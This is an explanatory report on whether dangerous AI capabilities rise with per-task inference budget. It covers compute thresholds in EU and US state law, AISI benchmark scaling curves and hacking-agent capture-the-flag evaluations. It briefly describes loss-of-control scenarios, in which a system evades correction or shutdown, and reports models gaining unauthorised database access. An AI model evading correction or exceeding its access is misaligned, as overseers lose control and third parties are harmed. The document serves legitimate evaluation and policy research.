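# Whether hazardous AI capabilities grow with inference budget as benchmark scores do

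## What is an inference budget, and what would a trigger based on it have to assume?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT uses computing power at two stages, training and inference. During training, the developer runs a very large body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. During inference, someone gives the finished model a question or an instruction, and the model computes a reply without changing its parameters.

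A language model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the number of tokens gives a fair first estimate of the total. An inference budget is the most computation a model may use when someone runs it on a single task, though the model may finish or give up well before reaching that limit. Developers and testers usually state the budget in tokens, although some use dollars, hours or a number of steps.

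AI systems often score higher on tests when they have a larger inference budget. If a larger budget also makes them better at attacking computer systems, helping with dangerous biology, or acting and doing AI research without supervision, this matters for the law, because the main rules for advanced models count only training computation. One possible response is a per-task compute trigger, under which legal duties begin when the computation spent on one task passes a set amount.

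### Three ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use a larger inference budget is to have the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it try an approach, notice an error and start again. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, brought this method to wide attention. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) recounts that the announcement included a chart showing o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rising with the computation spent on the task.

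A user can also make more attempts. A run is one continuous attempt at a task, and a user may launch ten or a thousand independent runs. Testers often report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. In practice, the model or its user still has to find the successful attempt among the failures. This requires a checker, which is anything that shows an answer is right, such as a test suite for a program or a login that works.

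The third way is a longer agent run. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Longer reasoning and longer agent runs are both serial scaling, which puts the larger budget into one longer run. Parallel scaling splits it across several independent runs.

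People combine these methods, which affects what counts as the budget. If a tester gives an agent ten runs of 50 million tokens each, the budget for the task is 500 million tokens, not 50 million. Budgets also vary widely. Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time.

### From tokens to operations

Laws state thresholds in floating-point operations, abbreviated FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The figure is the total number of operations, not the number performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

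A model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, because it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, count. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This gives the formula of six operations per parameter per token in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

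Take a budget of 50 million tokens, the length of several hundred novels, and a model with 100 billion active parameters:

2 × 100 billion × 50 million = 10^19 operations.

A total of 10^19 operations is one millionth of 10^25, the main training threshold in European law. It also takes little hardware time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 10^19 operations would take about nine hours. The same model would have to process 50 trillion tokens on a single task to reach 10^25 operations.

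The true figure is usually lower than 10^19, because an agent's token count tends to include the same text many times. At every turn the model receives the whole record of the run so far, with a little new text at the end. If each of 100 turns adds 5,000 tokens, the record ends at 500,000 tokens, but the model has received about 25 million in total. Providers avoid most of this work by caching, which means storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. With a perfect cache, the computer processes only the 500,000 new tokens, and the number of operations falls from about 5 × 10^18 to about 10^17. However, the true figure is raised by work that the rule leaves out, that of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which is small for short texts but can become substantial for very long ones.

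These figures are for a single task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that inference for all the users of a popular model can take several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more total computation than training.

### Training thresholds in current law

Regulators chose training compute for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler argue that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. They recommend it only as an initial filter. Exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should inform the choice of safeguards.

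The European Union's AI Act follows this pattern. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision, and can change the threshold. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

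These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later and can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still contains the 10^25 figure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass this threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

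The European count already includes some inference. Under the guidelines, developers should include computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, including computation used to generate non-public synthetic training data. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and keeps the best ten for training, the computation for all 100 counts. The count excludes computation that customers later use to run the model on a task.

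California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, explains that most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Developers that meet both tests must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From 2027, a state department will report every year on whether the thresholds are still appropriate.

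New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original act used computation to define a "large frontier developer", the category with the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version uses California's $500 million revenue test instead.

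Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, but the future of all three states' laws is uncertain because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office.

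### Why people began to consider counting inference

A training threshold works as a filter only while training largely determines what a model can do, and inference scaling weakens that link. Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying the inference budget by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying the computation used in pre-training (the main, initial phase of training) by 10^0.7, or roughly five. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. It would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds but behave like a model above them. Ord adds that many techniques of the time plateaued long before such multiples, meaning that more budget added almost nothing.

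Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list heavy use of inference as one way a developer could stay under a training-compute threshold while offering the capabilities the threshold is meant to catch. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice and found that none attaches any obligation to inference.

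Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect, and adding that amount to the training total. Adding the raw inference operations instead would make almost no difference, since adding 10^19 to 10^25 changes the sum by one part in a million. Their threshold would still apply to models. A per-task compute trigger would apply to a single task, so the same model could fall under the duties on one task and outside them on the next. Ord points out that any threshold that counts inference would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself.

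### What regulators and laboratories fear

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios the law names fall largely into three domains, which overlap with the risk categories in laboratories' own policies. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement.

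**Cyberattack.** A model could find weaknesses in software, write the code to exploit them and carry an attack through a network with little or no human direction. SB 53 refers to cyberattacks without "meaningful human oversight". Part of this has already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

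In biology, the main fear is what people could do with a model's help. Executive Order 14110 described the danger as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make or acquire biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The relevant quantity is uplift, the difference between what a person can achieve with the model and without it. SB 53 accordingly excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible.

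**Autonomy and AI research.** The first concern in this domain is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's wishes and evades attempts to correct or stop it. California's definition includes this scenario, and the European Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must address. The second concern is that AI takes over improving AI, so that progress moves faster than people can supervise it. Singer and colleagues call the full automation of this research "recursive self-improvement" and describe it as a challenge that California has yet to respond to.

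### Five conditions for a per-task trigger

Researchers measure how budget affects performance in these domains by giving models the same tasks at several budgets and plotting the results as a capability curve. A legislator who wanted to base a per-task compute trigger on these curves would have to accept five propositions.

1. **Hazardous performance rises with budget.** Models must do better at harmful tasks when they may spend more, and the gains must continue into the range where the legislator wants to draw the line.

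2. **The curve offers a non-arbitrary place for a line.** Some feature of the curve, such as a sudden jump in success, has to make one figure a better choice than half or double that figure. A log-linear curve, which rises by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles, has no such feature of its own. The reason for the line would then have to come from elsewhere, for example from a level of success that experts consider dangerous.

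3. **The line separates hazardous from ordinary work.** Programmers, mathematicians and biologists also give models long and expensive tasks. Most of their work would have to stay below the line, and most of the hazardous work above it.

4. **The line holds across models and over time.** A statute applies one figure to many models and may stand for years. The budget at which one model becomes dangerous would have to be close to the budget at which others do, and it could not fall quickly as models and scaffolds improve.

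5. **Test performance tracks real harm.** The curves come from simulated networks, written questions and set research problems. Higher scores on these would have to correspond to a greater chance of damage outside the test, where an attacker may face active defenders and a would-be weapon maker needs materials and laboratory skill.

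## How do ordinary benchmark scores change as the budget grows, and why?

Curves showing how scores on ordinary work, such as programming, mathematics and medicine, change with inference budget give a baseline for judging the curves for hazardous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most systematic set in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models budgets well above the usual ones on several benchmarks, and kept the scaffold and rules the same throughout the main experiment.

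### How AISI measured the curves

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. In TerminalBench, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it makes changes to real software projects. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench Hard has medical conversations that a second model marks against criteria written by doctors. The researchers used 86 to 100 tasks from each benchmark except FrontierMath, for which they had only 12. They also used existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the totals to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

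Each model attempted every task ten times, five times in each of two conditions. Each attempt could use up to 5 million input, output and reasoning tokens in total on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on each of the other three benchmarks.

Runs of this length exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Whenever the record of the run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold therefore had the model write a summary to replace the earlier turns, a method called compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run, while most published tests allow one. The run ended if a second model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

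In the no-feedback condition, the model received the same neutral acknowledgement after each answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the feedback condition, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

To draw the curve, McFadyen and colleagues took the best score that each run reached, s, and the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score, κ. The run counts as follows at a budget of t tokens:

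S(t) = 0 if t < κ, and S(t) = s if t ≥ κ.

The capability curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. If two of five runs solve a task, one after 1 million tokens and the other after 4 million, the curve is 0% up to 1 million tokens, 20% from there to 4 million, and 40% afterwards.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a run still counts as a success if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This is true even in the no-feedback condition. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in that condition, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves therefore show what a model can reach if someone can pick out its best answer, which is more than a user who can't check the answers would get.

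### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own budget limit with the score at the largest budget that published tests typically allow. The table gives the average gain across all six models and both conditions. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
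|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The conversion makes TerminalBench's gain look less negligible, because it came from a budget only 37% larger than usual. All six models were still improving at the limit. By contrast, SWE-Bench Pro scores were almost flat over the range tested, and HealthBench scores barely changed even though its budget grew more than 600-fold.

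The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a shorter account of the same line of research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement occurs at budgets below those that testers of these benchmarks already use.

The two largest gains are also uncertain. The spread around each average is nearly as large as the average (11.0 points for FrontierMath and 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam), so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath score is based on 12 problems, so each one is worth more than eight points.

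McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level when its slope over the last doubling of the budget was below one point per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, and most of the newer ones kept improving to larger budgets. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied the previous generation of models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It reported that every model did better with a larger budget, but that most stopped improving far below the maximum allowed.

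### Where more reasoning hardly helps

Scores on other benchmarks have followed a similar pattern to HealthBench's. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions in subjects including physics, medicine and mathematics. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1. With reasoning on, increasing the budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four models.

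Raising the token limit helps only if the model has something useful left to try. On average, the models used between 7% and 20% of the larger budget, so a higher limit had little chance of helping. Similarly, when models in AISI's experiment got no feedback, more than nine in ten runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and few ran out of tokens.

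Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, found no benefit from a higher reasoning setting on a different kind of work. Their agents had to sort scattered records, such as meeting notes and issue reports, into the right folder hierarchy. They compared reasoning settings for only one system, GPT-5.6 Terra, and its average score changed by −1.0 points at the higher setting (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7). This is weak evidence about budgets, because the higher setting used only 12% more tokens, about a sixth of a doubling.

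Their other test actually increased the budget by running the system three times on each task. Keeping the output closest to the other two lowered the score by 0.2 points, while taking a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three raised it by 4.5 points. So some runs produced better outputs, but the system had no good way to identify them.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) also found a weak correlation between tokens used and performance. It compared two coding agents at several levels of reasoning effort over 140 runs. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.28 for Claude Code and 0.01 for Codex.

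AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits most of the results so far. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit partly. The models had no tools, but submitting further answers within a run added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when they did not.

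### Repeated attempts

The simplest form of parallel scaling follows an exact formula. Suppose that a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, in 20 attempts, 87% in 40, and 98% in 80. Going from 20 to 40 attempts adds 23 percentage points, while going from 40 to 80 adds only 11.

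If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, it takes about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success, but if p is zero, no number of attempts helps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives examples of both results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. On a mathematics competition, taking the best of n answers raised accuracy by a steady amount each time n doubled. On hard versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, even very large numbers of calls to the model brought no significant improvement.

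The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it on an average can be badly misleading. If a model has a 10% chance on each of half the tasks in a benchmark and no chance on the rest, its average score on one attempt is 5%, as in the first example. After 20 attempts, its average reaches 44%, not the 64% the formula would predict from that 5%, and it can never exceed 50%.

Real benchmarks mix tasks with different values of p. The easier tasks are solved within the first attempts, so later successes come from tasks with a low p, and the average rises more slowly than the formula suggests for any single task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues) notes that although simple mathematics predicts that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, the negative logarithm of the average success rate over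 a whole suite follows a power law.

Pass@k also suits only a user who can tolerate many failures and needs a single success. For a user who needs every run to work, the relevant figure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. A model with p = 0.9 has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 73% chance of succeeding in all three. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found gaps of up to 24.9 points between pass@k and pass^k for the same agents. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

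### One long run or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used a whole token budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a success if any of the ten worked. Splitting the full budget into ten runs raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where they counted any above-median score as a success) and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains were much smaller on TerminalBench (66% to 72%), SWE-Bench Pro (67% to 70%) and FrontierMath (63% to 65%).

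The difference comes from how much work a single attempt requires. A model can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, so a tenth of the budget is enough, and a fresh start gives it another chance to find the right idea. An agent repairing a large program may need millions of tokens to succeed. Ten runs sharing a budget overtook one run using all of it at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

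Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These comparisons also favour splitting, because they assume that someone can recognise the one good run among ten.

The advantage of serial work is clearer in competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model solved about 49% of problems when it used 160,000 tokens to revise its earlier solutions, and 45% when it used the same number on independent attempts. Revision eventually stopped helping. Combining the two methods gave the highest scores, at budgets of up to 7.6 million tokens.

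### Why many curves are log-linear

Benchmark scores often rise log-linearly with inference budget, gaining a steady amount each time the budget doubles. AISI reports this pattern for its cybersecurity tests, and METR (2026) notes many published claims of the same pattern. Accuracy on individual tasks follows a different curve. When *Think More or Read More?* (2026) varied the number of tokens a model could generate on a single task, accuracy was near zero below the length a solution needs, rose sharply around that length, and then levelled off.

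A benchmark made of such tasks can still have a smooth curve. Suppose, as a simplification, that each task has a fixed requirement: the model always solves it with that many tokens and never with fewer. Take 100 tasks whose requirements range from 10,000 to 10.24 million tokens. The upper figure is 1,024 times the lower one, which is ten doublings. If the requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, ten tasks fall within each doubling:

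- 10 tasks need between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens
- 10 tasks need between 20,000 and 40,000 tokens
- and so on, up to the last 10, which need between 5.12 and 10.24 million.

Every doubling of the budget therefore adds ten points. If a is the smallest requirement and b the largest, the share of tasks solved at a budget B is

share solved = log(B/a) / log(b/a),

which is a straight line when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of B. The steady gain in points hides a steep rise in cost. Moving from 40 to 50 solved tasks takes an extra 160,000 tokens per task, and moving from 90 to 100 takes an extra 5.12 million.

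If the requirements cluster around one length, the curve is steeper in the middle and flatter at both ends, forming an S shape on the same axis. *EdgeBench* (2026) observed this as agents spent more time on tasks. The curves for individual tasks were often jagged, but the averages became smoother and closer to an S as more tasks were included. The middle of a wide S is hard to tell from a straight line. If the model cannot solve some tasks at any budget, the curve plateaus below 100%.

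In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues also explain the log-linear totals through curves for individual tasks. They distinguish serial scaling from repeated guessing. Under the pass@k formula, raising the chance of success on one task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, whatever the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 0.05, for example, the number of attempts rises from about 2 to 45. In the serial runs they analysed, the number of tokens to success on a given task varied within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale, so a long run is not equivalent to a series of repeated guesses.

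This explanation affects whether a curve can supply a non-arbitrary place for a legal threshold. The slope depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose, so adding more long tasks would change the same model's curve. Averaging also smooths out sharp rises on individual tasks. A model's total score could therefore rise log-linearly even if its score on one dangerous task jumped suddenly, but that jump would depend on the task and the model, and other tasks would have jumps at other budgets.

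It also limits what testers can predict. A full evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run, can use up to 27 billion tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with far fewer, using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens each, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

METR concludes that if performance is still rising at high levels of spending, a score at one fixed budget is not a satisfactory measure, and testers should report how much each increase in spending adds. When the curve is log-linear, this is the number of points gained per doubling of spending. Some quantities instead follow a power law, in which each doubling multiplies performance by a constant factor.

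### Tokens and human working time

The derivation doesn't explain why some tasks need so many more tokens than others. One likely reason is that they involve more work. For tasks that agents had solved, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time the task would take a skilled person. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR, with 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained hacking exercises), with 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

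In both sets, tasks that take people longer also needed more tokens. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If this exponent applies to tokens as a function of human time, a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI's own examples suggest a much steeper relationship. It writes that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so token use would rise 60-fold with an exponent of 1.0 and about 18-fold with an exponent of 0.7. If the rise from thousands to millions is a factor of 1,000, the exponent is about 1.7. With the same factor between an hour and a 40-hour week, it is about 1.9.

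Rounding may explain part of this, since "thousands" could mean 9,000 and "millions" could mean one million. The exponent may also describe human time as a function of tokens. Inverting it would then give a range of 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the examples but still below them. The abstract of *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, apparently the technical paper that AISI had announced, gives no exponent that would settle the question.

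This uncertainty makes a large difference for long tasks. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, a 40-hour task would need about 13 million with an exponent of 0.7, 40 million with an exponent of 1, and more than 750 million with an exponent of 1.8. The data indicate that in these two fields, tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest, but they don't support a conversion rate that a regulator could use.

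AISI notes that the variation around the trend is significant, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the minimum token count may change as models improve. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved. The lowest token count observed for a task can only fall as more agents try it, so these figures are not estimates of how many tokens a typical run would use.

Still, the relationship helps explain the log-linear pattern. Many benchmarks contain tasks that take people from minutes to days. If tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, and task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, then each doubling of the budget will add about the same number of tasks that can be solved.

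### Larger tasks and greater effort

If longer tasks need more tokens, spending on AI agents can rise either because they take on longer tasks or because they use more tokens on the same tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates these causes by comparing the agent's cost with that of a person doing the same work.

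Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for spending more on the same amount of work to get a better chance of success. For example, a person might charge $100 an hour, and an agent might complete a one-hour task for $10. If the agent completes a ten-hour task for $100, it spends ten times as much because the task is larger, but the cost is still 10% of what the person would charge. If it instead spends $80 on the one-hour task, perhaps by checking its work repeatedly or starting again, the cost rises to 80% of the human price. Only the $80 case counts as inference scaling.

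According to the post, any one model should show both patterns. For short tasks, doubling the spending should roughly double the length of task the model can complete. Beyond some length, returns diminish. In fields where answers are easy to check, for example, eight times the computation might only double the task length. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 came from models extending the first pattern to longer tasks, and that relatively little came from spending a larger share of what a human would cost for the same task.

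This is a hypothesis, and the post states that its graphs use invented data. Toby Ord, whose work on inference and governance prompted part of the argument, replied that the early range looks even more favourable in real data. He estimated by eye that, for some models, task length grew as fast as the fifth power of the compute used. AISI's figures could in principle test the idea. An exponent of about 1 would mean that an agent's token use grows in proportion to human time, while the steeper relationship in AISI's examples would mean that it grows faster than human time.

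The distinction matters for interpreting any capability curve because a benchmark average combines the two effects. Part of the rise comes from long tasks that now have enough budget to finish, and part comes from extra effort on tasks that already had enough. A rule based on tokens per task would apply equally to both, because a week of routine programming and a long attempt at one difficult problem could use the same amount of computation.

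### Newer and larger models

The curve also changes from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

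Reach increased on all six benchmarks. Between the oldest and the newest model, the estimated chance of unlocking a task of average difficulty rose by 25 percentage points on TerminalBench but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency was less consistent. Newer models used about a third fewer output tokens on TerminalBench but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

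A test at a small fixed budget can miss much of this progress, because the tasks a new model has just become able to solve are often the harder ones. A per-task trigger has the problem that different models achieve different results with the same number of tokens.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined how far inference can make up for less training. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds. He gathered public results on four benchmarks of science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents, grouped them by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens, then levelled off or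 fell. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally increased over time.

Ruiloba Portilla measured the tradeoff between training and inference at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, while models trained with a tenth of that computation needed 1.6 million. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which means that a tenfold reduction in training computation requires about 25 times more inference. This agrees with Ord's rule of thumb, which implies a factor of about 27. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both 14 and 25 fall within an earlier estimate he cites of 10 to 100 times more inference for a tenfold reduction in training.

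He concludes that training thresholds are still useful because there seems to be a ceiling on what inference can add for a given amount of training. The evidence for that ceiling is limited. His curves mostly compare different models, so a falling score at high token counts may mean that some weaker models write at length. It does not show that a particular model gets worse when it uses more tokens. The training compute for many commercial models is also an estimate. The four benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, and the analysis leaves out repeated sampling. It provides little evidence about long agent runs with tools, where AISI found several models still improving at 10 million tokens and beyond.

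## Do models solve more self-contained hacking tasks when given more budget?

Most measurements of how well AI models can hack use capture-the-flag tasks. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Extra budget should help, because the flag shows at once whether an attempt has worked, and testers can usually restore the target and let the model try again. Recent models solve more of these tasks when given more tokens, and were still improving at 50 million tokens per run. Weaker models stopped improving at much smaller budgets, and by spring 2026 one strong model needed only a small budget for the longest tasks in AISI's collection.

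### Early gains and early plateaus

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) made an early measurement of how far someone could improve a hacking agent with a little computation and no outside help. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, and the main test was 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark based on a competition for high school students. A single attempt of up to 20 turns succeeded 58% of the time. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, cost less than $36 and raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

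Part of this gain comes from a change in how success is counted. The 58% is for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If every task had a 58% chance of success, two attempts would give 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so plain repetition adds less, and an approach in which the agent learned from its failed attempts did better than plain repetition. Scores rose with more attempts (up to 10) and more turns per attempt (up to 30), with diminishing returns. In longer runs, the agent often got stuck and repeated the same command.

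Wei and colleagues also point out that whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. An attacker can try repeatedly on a copy of a program, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. In the second case, they assume the attacker has only one attempt, which rules out retrying, the easiest way to use extra budget.

Plateaus also appeared in a test by several governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed open models, Model E and Model F, on InterCode and on Cybench, a harder set of tasks from professional-level competitions. The models attempted each task ten times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the testers also tried a limit of 5 million. For both models, returns began to diminish before 1 million tokens.

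Hitting a token limit is weak evidence that a model would succeed with a larger budget. Model E had a success rate of only about 10% on Cybench and ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, and Seah and colleagues conclude that the model was using its tokens unproductively. Model F usually gave up long before the limit.

Making more attempts looked more promising than making each attempt longer. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. Another attempt at those tasks has a real chance of success even if a longer run does not.

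Token use in the exercise also depended heavily on the scaffold. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, success rates fell only slightly because the models found workarounds, but token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

### Newer models and 50 million tokens

Stronger models gave a different result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organisation used part of its private collection of hacking tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training than public tasks. The organisations compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month.

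AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both kept long runs going by compacting the earlier history. AISI writes that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

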